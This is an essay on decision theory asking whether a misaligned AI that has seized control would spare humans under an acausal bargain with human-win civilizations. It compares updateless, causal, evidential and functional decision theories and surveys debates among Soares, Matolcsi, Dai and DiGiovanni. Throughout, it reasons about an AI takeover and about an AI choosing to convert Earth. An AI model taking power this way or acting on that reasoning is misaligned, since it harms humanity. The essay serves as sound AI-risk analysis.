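# Whether a misaligned AI that has already won would keep a bargain to spare humans

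## The bargain and what changes once the AI knows it has won

Some writers on AI risk think a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, might spare humans even after it has seized control of the world and nobody on Earth can stop or reward it. It would do so as its side of a bargain with people it will never meet. Those people live in a different world, where humans aligned their AI (gave it goals that fit their own) and kept control. A world that a misaligned AI takes over is an AI-win world, and a world where humans keep control is a human-win world. Under the bargain, the AI spares humans where it wins, and human-win civilizations spend resources on the goals of AIs they predict would do so. A civilization that spends resources this way is called a payer.

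The usual toy case in this literature is an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it has won and can turn Earth and everything else within reach into paperclips. If it spares Earth, it gives up one planet's worth of paperclips out of an enormous total. In another world, where the takeover never happened, a human civilization covers ten planets with paperclips because it has worked out that this AI would have spared Earth had it won. Together, the two worlds contain more paperclips than if the AI had taken everything, and people are alive in both.

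The humans agree to this because each additional planet is worth less to them than the last. A civilization spread over many galaxies would hardly miss ten planets, and many of its members may care a good deal whether the people in the other world live. Someone who valued the ten-billionth planet as much as the first would refuse, because giving up ten planets to save one is a bad trade unless the AI was much more likely to win than the humans.

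No signal or physical influence passes between the two worlds. The payer cannot see whether Earth is still there, and the AI cannot check that anyone has made a single paperclip on its behalf. The bargain is therefore acausal, meaning that each side acts on its prediction of the other. The payer studies the kinds of AI that its own history came close to producing and works out what each would have done after a victory. The AI estimates how likely a civilization like humanity's was to win, to want this deal, and to judge the AI's conduct correctly. According to *Acausal Trade*, an entry in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, an agent can start reasoning this way without knowing any particular partner. Humans, for example, already know that other people have goals, constraints and ways of thinking much like their own.

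Whether the civilization makes the paperclips has to depend on its prediction of how the AI will behave. If it made them for every AI it could imagine, well behaved or not, the paperclip-maximizer would take Earth and get the ten planets as well.

The present debate goes back to 2022, when Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, denied that decision theory would save humanity. Some people expected an AI with a sophisticated decision theory to share the universe out of something like fellow feeling with other reasoners. Soares objected that such an AI would share only when sharing got it more of what it wants, and that humans mostly can't arrange that. David Matolcsi replied in 2024 that Soares had refuted the weaker versions of the idea but missed the strongest, in which civilizations where humans won provide the reward and run simulations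 that leave a newly victorious AI unsure whether it has really won.

### Prior, policy, and two questions that are easy to run together

The difficulty is that the AI now knows it has won. Before the takeover, it might have given humans a one-in-five chance of keeping control. The probabilities an agent holds before taking some piece of information into account are its prior. An agent updates when it revises those probabilities on new information and decides by the revised ones. An AI that updates on its own victory puts the chance that humans kept control at zero.

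An agent can also decide by choosing a policy. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a 2023 forum post, defines a policy as a mapping from observations to actions, or a rule for what to do in every situation the agent might meet. "Spare Earth if I win" is part of a policy, and an agent can assess it before knowing whether it will win. An updateless agent picks the policy that is best according to its prior and then follows it, whatever it later learns.

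Whether an agent should update is a separate question from the older dispute between causal and evidential decision theory, which is about what an agent should treat as depending on its choice. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best effects. One who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrate the difference with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her exact psychological twin, who are in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The CDT agent defects because her choice cannot affect her twin's, and defecting gets her an extra $1,000 whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so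 each gets $1,000. The EDT agent cooperates because learning that she had cooperated would be excellent news, since it would be strong evidence that her twin had cooperated too.

Neither prisoner learns anything partway through, so the example doesn't involve updating. In their usual forms, CDT and EDT both update on new information, and they differ only on whether to count outcomes that a choice is evidence for but doesn't cause.

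Two newer theories change more than that. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure, so it cooperates with the twin. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses in a similar way, but always from its prior. *Timeline of decision theory*, an online chronology, traces UDT to a post that Wei Dai published on LessWrong on August 13, 2009. The distinction between the two theories is not always clear. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT also compares whole policies rather than single acts.

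### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), which is a few months older than UDT, presents a problem that isolates the effect of updating. A being called Omega, which predicts people's choices and never lies, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would hand over the $100 on tails.

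Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, because a refuser neither pays on tails nor collects on heads. After the toss, paying means a sure loss of $100. The coin is down and the $10,000 is never coming.

Nesov ruled out the easy reasons to pay. The deal happens only once, so a reputation for paying is useless. You could have committed yourself by signing a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing, but you first hear of the game after the coin has landed. A postscript makes the coin deterministic, so even if there are many parallel worlds, it lands tails in nearly all of them, and few copies of you get the money. Nesov then asked readers whether giving up the $100 counts as winning, and left the question open.

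CDT and EDT agents both keep their money, because handing over the bill has no good effects and learning that one had done it would be bad news. Yet either agent would gladly have agreed to pay if asked the day before. *Updateless Decision Theory*, another LessWrong wiki entry, calls this dynamic inconsistency: the agent's later choices go against what it would earlier have wanted them to be. A UDT agent pays. Everyone accepts both the expected gain of $4,950 and the sure loss, but they disagree about which should guide the person standing in front of Omega.

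### Why the hitchhiker is an easier case

People who hope that a victorious AI would keep its bargains often have Parfit's hitchhiker in mind. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a ride to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce this but detects lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values her life at $1,000,000.

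Once in the city, a CDT agent won't pay because she has nothing more to gain by it. An EDT agent won't pay either, since she is already safe and would rather not learn that she is out $1,000. If they know this about themselves in advance, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them in the desert. Suppose the driver can tell whether a promise is sincere 99 times in 100. Then someone who will pay gets the ride 99 times in 100, which is worth $989,010 on average compared with certain death, after subtracting the payment. Someone who won't pay gets it one time in 100, which is worth $10,000.

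The hitchhiker at the cash machine is alive because the driver foresaw that she would pay, whereas the person facing Omega has received nothing and never will. Abram Demski's short post *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates problems along this line. In all-upside cases, the gain from choosing as one's earlier self would have wished goes to the person choosing. In mixed-upside cases, of which counterfactual mugging is the standard example, it goes to other possible selves that the chooser no longer believes in. Demski adds that the claim of a higher expected value is then "quite subjective", since it depends entirely on the prior. Unlike the case for paying the driver, the case for paying Omega therefore depends on the probability of heads. With Nesov's sums, the paying policy would break even if that probability were 1 in 101 and lose money if it were any lower.

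An AI could in principle be in the hitchhiker's position, if it had won only because humans saw in its workings that it would share and let it out for that reason. Soares doubts that humans can read an AI anywhere near that well. The bargain with human-win civilizations does not require the humans in the AI's own world to do so, because those civilizations do the reading in another world, with a winner's resources and plenty of time. But this also puts the AI in the mugging victim's position instead of the hitchhiker's, because the benefit comes only in worlds where the AI lost.

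### How well the mugging fits

Most of the pieces line up.

| Counterfactual mugging | The bargain |
|---|---|
| The coin toss | Whether humans align their AI in time |
| Tails: Omega asks for $100 | AI-win world |
| Heads: Omega may pay $10,000 | Human-win world |
| Handing over $100 | Leaving Earth to the humans |
| The $10,000 | Planets that a payer devotes to the AI's goals |
| Omega's prediction | The payer's prediction of what the AI would do after winning |
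| Omega's request | None; the AI has to think of the bargain for itself |

The comparison with Omega is weakest at the coin toss. Omega announces a fair toss, which could have gone the other way, but nobody tells the AI that its victory was a matter of luck. The AI may look back and conclude that alignment was far too hard for the humans in its world, so they were never going to win. In that case, it is unclear what a prior that gave them a real chance described, other than someone's ignorance.

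In Nesov's postscript, the heads world is merely possible, but the world where humans won may actually exist. If physics does contain many branches, and humans kept control in a decent share of them, then winning tells the AI which branch it is in, but the others still exist. Civilizations there are making paperclips or not, depending on what they predict the AI will do. The AI's position is then closer to that of the prisoner with the twin. Even an agent that updates on having won could keep the bargain if it reasons evidentially or in the manner of FDT, though a CDT agent would refuse. If the human-win world is only something that might have been, evidential reasoning alone gives the AI no reason to keep the bargain, and the outcome depends on whether it updates. People who discuss the bargain don't always say which case they mean.

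The AI has no known predictor either. In Nesov's problem, you know that Omega is honest. The AI has to use its general picture of how civilizations like humanity's behave to infer who would reward it for sparing humans, and other parties might reward other conduct. A commenter under Nesov's post gave the example of No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If q is the chance that you are dealing with No-mega, paying Omega is the better policy only if 4,950 × (1 − q) exceeds 10,000 × q, so q must be below about one third. Other commenters replied, reasonably, that in Nesov's problem Omega is standing in front of you and No-mega is only hypothetical. That reply doesn't help the AI, which has met neither and has to weigh civilizations that would reward it for sparing humans against anyone who might reward something else.

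Omega's coin is fair by stipulation, but no one has settled what probability the AI should assign to a human win, or as of what date it should assess that probability. Two updateless AIs with different priors could both reason flawlessly and still disagree about whether to spare Earth.

One last difference is who benefits. The person who receives the $10,000 on heads is the same person who would have paid on tails. In a world where humans win, the misaligned AI may never have run, and the bargain benefits its goal. This suits a paperclip-maximizer that values paperclips wherever they are. An AI that cared only about its own continued existence, or only about its own surroundings, would gain nothing from ten planets of paperclips elsewhere, so humans would have to find something else to give it.

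### The sums

Made-up numbers can illustrate what the bargain requires. Suppose the AI gives up c = 1 planet by sparing Earth, and a victorious human civilization that takes part in the bargain gives b = 10 planets to the goals of an AI that it predicts would spare Earth. Let p be the prior chance that humans win, and r the chance that a victorious human civilization predicts the AI correctly and gives the planets. Suppose the AI values every planet equally, whichever world it is in, and that an AI that would take Earth gets nothing from the humans.

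The policy of sparing brings in r·b planets on average if the humans win, and costs c planets if the AI wins. Judged from the prior, it beats the policy of taking everything when

p·r·b > (1 − p)·c.

Solving for p gives p > c/(r·b + c). If payers never fail (r = 1), the AI should spare Earth whenever the prior chance of a human win was above 1/11, or about 9%. If only one in ten pays (r = 0.1), the chance has to be above 1/2. The same formula applies to the mugging, where c = $100, b = $10,000 and r = 1, so paying breaks even at p = 1/101.

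| Chance that a payer predicts correctly and pays (r) | Sparing is better if p is above | Expected gain from sparing when p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/11 | +1.2 planets |
| 0.5 | 1/6 | +0.2 planets |
| 0.1 | 1/2 | −0.6 planets |

At one chance in five, then, the bargain stands or falls on the payers' reliability, and the tipping point is r = 0.4.

Mistakenly rewarding AIs that would have taken Earth also weakens the incentive to spare it, because an AI then has some chance of a reward either way. The incentive depends on the difference between the chance of a reward for sparing Earth and the chance of a reward for not sparing it. A civilization that rewards 60% of the AIs that would spare Earth and 50% of those that wouldn't gives an AI no more reason to spare it than one with r = 0.1 that never rewards AIs that would take Earth.

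Payers can make up for poor odds, up to a point, by offering more. If p were only 1%, even perfectly reliable payers would have to give more than 99 planets for the one, and payers with r = 0.1 would have to give more than 990. For a civilization that owns galaxies, either amount is tiny.

If an AI considers the world where humans win a mere possibility and updates on its own victory, it sets p to 0. The left side of the inequality is then 0, while the loss on the right is still a full planet. Humans cannot change this by raising b from ten planets to ten thousand galaxies, because b is multiplied by 0.

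## The case that the AI keeps everything

Suppose there is only one world, and the AI has won it. Humans could have won but didn't. The AI can turn all N planets within its reach into paperclips, or it can spare Earth and convert the other N − 1. As before, if humans had won, they would have given ten planets to the goals of an AI they expected to spare Earth.

A CDT agent asks what each act would bring about. Sparing Earth brings about one planet's worth fewer paperclips. It doesn't bring about any payer's paperclips, because nothing the AI does after its victory can affect people it cannot reach. The agent doesn't even need a view on whether payers exist, since it can work out the total in every case:

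| | Payers make ten planets of paperclips | Payers make none |
|---|---|---|
| The AI takes Earth | N + 10 | N |
| The AI spares Earth | N + 9 | N − 1 |

In both columns, the AI gets one more planet by taking Earth than by sparing it. Raising the reward to ten thousand planets adds the same amount to both cells of the first column, so the gap stays at one planet and a CDT agent refuses the bargain however large the reward.

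An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about which column it is in. If payers exist and predict well, an AI that spares Earth should expect the first column, and one that takes Earth should expect the second. The agent then compares N + 9 with N and spares Earth, for the same reason that the EDT prisoner cooperates with her twin.

That reasoning requires human winners who would reward the AI, though. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) defines an updating EDT agent as one that takes the best available act, using probabilities updated on everything it knows when it acts. This AI knows it has won. If it takes its win to show that no human-win world exists, the first column has probability zero whichever act it chooses. Sparing Earth then gives N − 1 and taking it gives N. Even if human winners would have predicted the AI's choice correctly, none exist to reward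 it, so the EDT agent refuses too.

Neither the AI that spares Earth nor the AI that takes it has miscalculated. The AI that takes Earth can agree that, by its old prior, the policy of sparing Earth had the higher expected value. The usual objection is that such agents do worse on average, so no good decision theory would produce them. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) answer in *Winning isn't enough* that "winning" gives very little guidance, because people who disagree about decision theory also disagree about what counts as winning. In the only world the refusing AI believes in, taking Earth yields more paperclips than sparing it.

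### Why the earlier plan doesn't bind

Before the takeover, the same AI might have wanted its later self to spare Earth. Many people think this earlier wish should give the later AI some reason to do so. Anthony DiGiovanni, who worked on this question partly at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit, thinks it gives no reason unless the earlier AI had some way to enforce it.

The question is whether rationality requires any connection between what someone does now and what they believed or planned at another time. Philosophers call such requirements diachronic norms. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, takes up the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality. On this view, you at time 0 and you at time 1 are two decision-makers who mostly share values but have different evidence, and neither has a privileged point of view. The first one's plans matter to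 the second in the way another person's plans would. If the two together end up worse off than they could have been, that is an unlucky result of two agents' choices, and neither need have been irrational.

A long-standing argument for diachronic norms, which require a person's attitudes or choices to fit together over time, is that without them someone can sell you one bet today and another tomorrow that together guarantee a loss. Hedden, in a passage quoted in a comment under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, rejects this argument as question-begging. Everyone accepts that two people can predictably harm each other without either being irrational. The argument assumes that this is not true of two stages of one person, which is the point in dispute.

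DiGiovanni considers several objections. One is that the earlier self can simply intend to pay. He replies that an intention doesn't bind the later self, any more than declaring your support for a social norm obliges other people to follow it. Another objection is that the later self is choosing a policy, and paying is the best policy. But it is best only according to the prior, which reflects uncertainty about something the later self knows, so the objection assumes the updatelessness it is meant to support.

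The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a more vivid objection, about Parfit's hitchhiker. In the desert, she would gladly rig a bomb to blow off her arm if she failed to pay the driver in the city. Carlsmith asks why she doesn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares this to a case where your mother, who wants you alive at least as much as you do, meets you and the driver after the ride. The driver, who is too feeble to hurt anyone, tells her to burn $5. Nobody would ask why she doesn't just burn the money, because you are already safe and burning it would achieve nothing.

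He concedes that the earlier self should bind the later one if it really can, and that it may even be sensible to talk yourself into believing in updatelessness beforehand. On counterfactual mugging, he thinks you should commit to paying if you get the chance before the coin lands, but should refuse if you are "born into" the problem. An AI that first thinks of the bargain after its victory is born into it in this sense.

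People who favor paying often say it is obvious, on reflection, that one should. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, argues that a strong feeling about the verdict can help you find a reason for it but isn't itself a reason, and that you have to assess any reason you find on its own merits. This applies equally to people who feel that it would be mad to hand over $100 for nothing. DiGiovanni's reason for refusing is that the world where the coin landed the other way doesn't exist.

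Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Dynamic rationality* gives the impression that most of his fellow philosophers don't believe in diachronic norms, which are rules of rationality that link your attitudes or actions at different times. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?* argues against such norms on the grounds that acting rationally means doing what makes most sense from your present perspective, which doesn't include what you cared about last week. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, disagrees and defends norms on how beliefs should change over time. But norms on belief wouldn't by themselves make the AI keep the bargain. The most familiar one requires you to revise your probabilities on new evidence, which is how the AI became certain that it had won. To keep the bargain, the AI would need a norm that requires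 it to *act* on probabilities it no longer holds.

### DiGiovanni and Dai

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, is the best-known person on the other side. He and DiGiovanni argued about this in the comments under Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). Matolcsi wanted people to commit now to rewarding well-behaved AIs after a human victory, when doing so might no longer feel urgent. Dai didn't see what would make the commitment binding. He compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, which the child will ignore as an adult.

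DiGiovanni strongly agreed, and asked how Dai could then endorse UDT, which requires a later self to act against its own interests as it then sees them. Dai answered that he no longer fully endorsed UDT. He still thought it better than any other specific approach he knew, but thought it had many open problems. If his future self followed something like it, he said, it would be because he judged it right, not because of an earlier commitment.

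DiGiovanni then wrote that the real world is the only one he cares about for its own sake. The usual argument for acting as if one cared about nonexistent worlds relies on diachronic norms, and he sees no independent motivation for those. He therefore thinks it would be a mistake to pretend that his preferences were different. He was also unconvinced by the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematically possible world is real.

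Dai found it puzzling that your time 0 self would want to overrule your time 1 self. If you care only about the real world and are sure there is just one, your time 1 self is in a strictly better position to decide, because it has learned more about which world is real. Dai thought the conflict would make more sense for someone who believed that all the worlds were real and whose concern kept narrowing to the ones they might still be in, because the two selves would then want different things. But he found it counterintuitive for an altruist to care in that way.

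DiGiovanni replied with the example of the hitchhiker. In the desert, she was better off if the driver predicted that she would pay, but at the cash machine she is better off keeping the money. Her incentives have changed because of what she now knows, and DiGiovanni thought it confusing to call this a difference in values.

This reply answers much of Dai's puzzle. More information usually can't hurt you, because you can ignore it. It can hurt, though, when someone else has predicted how you will use it, so an earlier self can want to restrict the choices of a later self who knows more. The hitchhiker is the easier case, but DiGiovanni's position also covers counterfactual mugging. He cares about the heads world only while it might be real, so he stops caring about it once the coin lands tails, even though his values haven't changed.

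Dai and DiGiovanni had discussed a related question a few months earlier, in the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. Dai observed that agents who expect their later selves to update would often rather turn those selves into agents that don't. If most did so, almost everyone who ever makes a decision would be updateless, and Dai found it odd that updating, if correct, would be so rare. DiGiovanni didn't find it odd, since those agents are updateless because their predecessors bound them, and he has no such predecessor. Dai allowed that updating might be right for agents with values like DiGiovanni's, but left open whether having such values is itself a mistake. DiGiovanni grants in the post that he can't call someone wrong for taking updatelessness as a bedrock principle.

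Neither man thinks he has refuted the other. Dai no longer claims that an agent must be updateless, and DiGiovanni no longer disputes the case of an AI that bound itself while it still had the chance. Nothing Dai said in either thread gives an AI a reason to spare Earth if it did not bind itself and cares only about a single real world where it has won.

### What a paperclip-maximizer cares about

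In the literature, *indexical* values depend on which world an agent is in, or on its place in that world. An agent with such values may care only about what is real, as DiGiovanni does, or only about the part of reality it is in. DiGiovanni asked Dai which of these two kinds he meant.

Dai had worked on the second kind much earlier, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, which describes three ways to build a selfish agent. The first agent cares only about its own perceptions. The second has a fixed goal that contains a detailed description of the agent, written in when the agent is made. The third starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. The first and third refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Dai also objects that they would want to rewrite themselves if they could.

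An instruction like "maximize paperclips" is ambiguous in the same way. A reader of Dai's post pointed out that an ideal reward-seeking agent pays if its goal is revenue across all its copies, but not if its goal is revenue "in this timeline". The paperclip instruction has at least four readings. The table shows what an EDT agent that updates would do under each, assuming that payers predict well and offer enough.

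| What the AI wants more of | Only the AI-win world exists | Human-win worlds exist as well |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips that its own sensors register | Refuses | Refuses |
| Paperclips in the world it is in | Refuses | Refuses |
| Paperclips that exist anywhere | Refuses | Can pay |
| Paperclips in all possible worlds, weighted by a fixed prior | Can pay | Can pay |

The third reading seems closest to the ordinary meaning of the words. A paperclip that doesn't exist is not a paperclip, so a trading partner that never existed has contributed nothing. But "maximize paperclips" doesn't limit the goal to the AI's own world. An AI that ignored paperclips in another real world would need an extra clause in its goal. Dai's complaint about altruists would also apply to it, because it would care about paperclips everywhere until it found out where it was, and then stop caring about most of them.

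That doesn't make the second reading unlikely in an actual AI. Training acts on what a system does in its own surroundings, so the resulting goal could easily be about those surroundings. This is an empirical question, and neither Dai nor DiGiovanni offers evidence on it. But a goal as simple as making paperclips does not have to depend on the AI's location, so the general case for refusing can't assume that it does and has to rely on the claim that no human-win world exists.

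### When the human-win worlds are real

That claim may be false. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every physically possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, and each branch has a weight that acts as its probability. If humans kept control in some branches, the AI learns from its victory only that it isn't in one of them. Similarly, a woman who wakes up in one of two towns and finds out which one learns nothing about whether the other exists.

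An EDT agent that updates can then keep the bargain. If it decides to spare Earth, that is strong evidence that AIs of its kind do so, and therefore that trading partners who predict accurately have foreseen this and are making paperclips. If it instead takes Earth, it should expect that they aren't. Because it wants paperclips wherever they are, learning that it had spared Earth would be good news. DiGiovanni favors EDT, so his objection to caring about unreal worlds doesn't give this AI a reason to refuse.

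A CDT agent still refuses the bargain, even if the payers exist. Its choice has no effect on another branch, so it ends up one planet ahead by taking Earth, as the table at the start of this section shows.

The sums need one change. Let *h* be the total weight of the human-win worlds and *a* the total weight of the worlds where an AI of this kind has won. Sparing Earth is better when

h·r·b > a·c.

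This is the earlier inequality with *h* in place of p and *a* in place of 1 − p. The earlier p measured the AI's ignorance, and it fell to zero when the AI learned that it had won. *h* measures how much of reality consists of human-win worlds, and winning doesn't change that. To be worth taking, the reward b has to exceed a·c/(h·r). With c at one planet, that gives:

| Weight of human-win worlds against AI-win worlds | Reward needed if r = 1 | Reward needed if r = 0.1 |
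|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 4 planets | 40 planets |
| 1 to 10 billion | 10 billion planets | 100 billion planets |
| 1 to 2⁷⁵ | 3.8 × 10²² planets | 3.8 × 10²³ planets |

The first row corresponds to the one-in-five chance used earlier. The other two come from an argument in the comments under Matolcsi's post, where Nate Soares warned against using one's own uncertainty to set the weights of branches. You might be 50/50 on whether humanity can solve alignment because you don't know how hard the problem is, but the answer could still be much the same in nearly every branch, so that humans survive in almost all of them or almost none. He suggested that, given that humanity fails, branches where the same people survive might have less than one part in 2⁷⁵ of the weight. He chose 75 because at roughly that exponent, a surviving civilization would have to give up its entire universe to get back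 one star.

Matolcsi thought the world too chaotic for that. A war over Taiwan could halt chip production and change the outcome without altering any fact of computer science. He added that if things were so nearly settled, Soares would do more good by buying malaria nets than by working on AI safety. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued that if Soares's existence lowers the chance of an AI takeover by even one in ten billion, and his birth depended on about one bit of quantum chance decades ago, then a few bits of luck back then shift the odds by far more than one part in 2⁷⁵. Greenblatt admitted that one surviving branch in ten billion would still be "rough from a trade perspective." Soares largely accepted the point for branches that split off 50 years ago. For branches that split off now, his best guess was that saving a doomed Earth would take more than 75 lucky quantum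 events, though he said he hadn't thought about it in detail.

The date of the split also determines who would reward the AI. Branches that split off late contain the same people, who would badly want to rescue their other selves, but if failure was already nearly certain by then, those branches have very little weight. Counting earlier splits adds more survivors, up to every species that ever evolved and kept control of its AI. These have much more weight but many more doomed worlds to rescue, so each AI's share of the reward shrinks. Sparing humans may also require the AI to give up more than one planet. Matolcsi noted that keeping them physically alive could delay the AI by a year, and survivors would struggle to compensate it for that if they were as rare as one branch in a billion.

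Winning also gives the AI evidence about the weights themselves. Suppose that before the takeover it thought alignment was equally likely to be easy, with humans winning in 90% of worlds by weight, or hard, with humans winning in 10%. Under that prior, *h* and *a* both average one half, and sparing Earth is worthwhile if r·b is more than one planet. Winning AIs are nine times as common if alignment is hard, so an AI that updates in proportion will now put 90% on "hard". The gains from sparing Earth are then (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9)·r·b = 0.18·r·b, and the losses are (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1)·c = 0.82·c, so the AI will spare Earth only if r·b is more than about 4.6 planets.

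The AI-win worlds count twice in this sum, because they make "hard" more probable and each gives up a planet. Finnveden, in his running notes (*Lukas Finnveden's Shortform*), regards such double counting as an avoidable error. He thinks an EDT agent should keep its prior and revise only its view of whose actions it controls. Its minimum acceptable offer would then fall back to one planet. DiGiovanni sees no error in letting evidence about the world and the reach of one's choice both affect the decision. An agent can also avoid the issue by discarding only hypotheses under which nobody would see what it sees. It then keeps both "easy" and "hard" at 50%, since some AIs win under either, and its minimum is also one planet. So even among EDT agents that believe in the other worlds and want paperclips there, one that updates in proportion would turn down an offer of r·b = 3 planets that the others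 would take.

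## The case that the AI pays because it chooses policies, not single acts

An updateless AI has a reason to spare Earth even if the worlds where humans win aren't real. It judges whole policies from its prior, so if the best policy includes sparing Earth after it wins, it spares Earth.

Formally, a policy π assigns an act π(x) to each observation x. Write P(w) for the prior probability of world w, and U(w, π) for the value of what happens in w if the agent has policy π, including whatever others do because they predict it. The updateless agent chooses the π that maximizes

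Σ P(w) · U(w, π), summed over all worlds w,

and does π(x) when it observes x. An updating agent waits until it has observed x, and then chooses the act a that maximizes

Σ P(w | x) · U(w, a).

The second formula replaces the policy in the first with an act, and P(w) with P(w | x). In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out that an agent has to both choose among policies and use P(w) to act as it would have committed itself to act. If the AI chose among policies but still used P(w | x), it would assign probability zero to the worlds where humans win, and would still see no point in sparing Earth.

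According to the wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent using Dai's UDT 1.0 chooses among acts, while one using his later UDT 1.1 chooses among policies, and both judge from the prior. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) formalizes both versions, modeling the world as a sequence of programs and the agent as an algorithm that maps an input to an output. The change matters when copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose Omega copies you, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays them only if one picks A and the other picks B. A copy that chooses only its own act has no reason to prefer either letter. Copies that choose a policy can both arrive at "1 picks A, 2 picks B", as long as they break ties the same way. The bargain needs no such coordination, so both versions give the same answer about it.

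A policy can also be more selective than "always spare" or "always take". Suppose the prior probabilities are 20% for a human victory, 40% for an easy AI victory, and 40% for a hard-fought AI victory. The AI loses one planet by sparing Earth after an easy victory, but 50 after a hard-fought one, because keeping people alive then delays everything else. Payers predict the AI's policy perfectly. For each of the two kinds of AI victory, they give the AI five planets if it would spare Earth after that kind.

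| Policy | Expected cost | Expected reward | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Earth after any victory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spare Earth only after an easy victory | 0.4 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Spare Earth only after a hard victory | 20 | 1 | −19 |
| Spare Earth after any victory | 20.4 | 2 | −18.4 |

The AI adopts the policy in the second row. If it wins easily, it leaves Earth alone, even though it knows it has won and is giving up a planet. If it wins the hard way, it takes Earth.

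### Counterfactuals without labels

Soares thinks it is a common misconception that such an agent is keeping a promise to its earlier self. In an argument about whether other civilizations would pay to save humanity, he said that he would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker without having committed to anything. When he imagines not paying at the cash machine, he imagines dying in the desert, whereas a CDT agent imagines being in the city with an extra $1,000. Both know they are in the city, but they differ over which counterfactual should guide the choice.

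Soares applied this to the humans or aliens who win. He expects competent civilizations to look for the points where their own history could have gone wrong, find whoever could rescue those branches, and reward them, because their counterfactuals don't carry a label saying "this branch is the real branch". They would prefer a multiverse where the survivors give up a little and everyone lives to one where nobody does and the unlucky branches die. Even after it has won, an AI that reasons this way about paperclips would compare a multiverse where AIs like it spare Earth and the winners in other branches make paperclips in return with one where neither happens.

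He doesn't conclude that the bargain will save anyone. He argues that a competent civilization has better uses for the same resources, such as buying off the AI that a small group of its own rogues might have launched too early. So one can accept his account of counterfactuals and still expect the payers to offer humanity's AI too little to spare humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares formalize this style of reasoning as functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent's model of the world has a separate variable for what her decision procedure would output on each possible observation. When she observes something, she changes which of these variables she imagines setting and works out what else would be different. She does not rule out the worlds that conflict with what she observed.

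Their main illustration is a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Box A holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in box B if the predictor expected the agent to leave box A behind on seeing box B full. CDT and EDT agents who see that box B is full take both boxes, since the million is already there. The FDT agent reasons that if her decision procedure produced "take both", box B would probably be empty, so she takes only box B. On average, people who reason like her leave with $990,010 and people who take both leave with $11,000.

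This case resembles the hitchhiker's, because the person gives up $1,000 when she can already see the million. Their blackmail problem is closer to the victorious AI's situation. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret and cost the agent $1,000,000 unless she wires $1,000 within a day. He can't stop the program once it is running, so he starts it only if he predicts that she will pay. Suppose he wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time. Always paying costs $1,000, because he always targets a payer, while always refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. The FDT agent therefore refuses even after she receives the blackmail letter, when she can tell that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her the full million. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay.

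An agent willing to lose a million dollars in her own world to follow the policy with the best average outcome would presumably give up one planet for the same reason.

This argument doesn't require the AI to control events in another world. In *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, Soares denies that he personally can control the past, but says that his decision procedure controls the future in front of each of its instances. If two calculators do the same sum, neither causes the other's answer, but it would be odd to imagine one answer changing without the other. The payer's prediction and the AI's choice are related in the same way, to the extent that the payer predicts well.

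DiGiovanni, in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, is puzzled that so many people are confident in this picture of an agent as an algorithm. He points out that someone who thinks of herself as a physical thing and follows evidential decision theory also cooperates with her exact copy, and he is right that this case can't settle whether the picture is correct. But an agent can also be updateless without the picture, as MacDermott and colleagues show by treating updatelessness and the picture as separate questions.

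They sort decision theories by whether the theories update and by whether they connect a choice to its results through evidence, physical causes, or logical dependence, as in the calculator example. The first two columns of results below are theirs. The last column extends the same reasoning to a bargain where humans might have won but no world exists where they did, and where the payers offer enough.

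| Theory | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin | Transparent boxes | The bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Cooperates | Takes both | Takes Earth |
| CDT | Defects | Takes both | Takes Earth |
| FDT with updating | Cooperates | Takes both | Takes Earth |
| EDT without updating | Cooperates | Takes one | Spares Earth |
| CDT without updating | Defects | Takes one | Depends on how payers predict |
| FDT | Cooperates | Takes one | Spares Earth |

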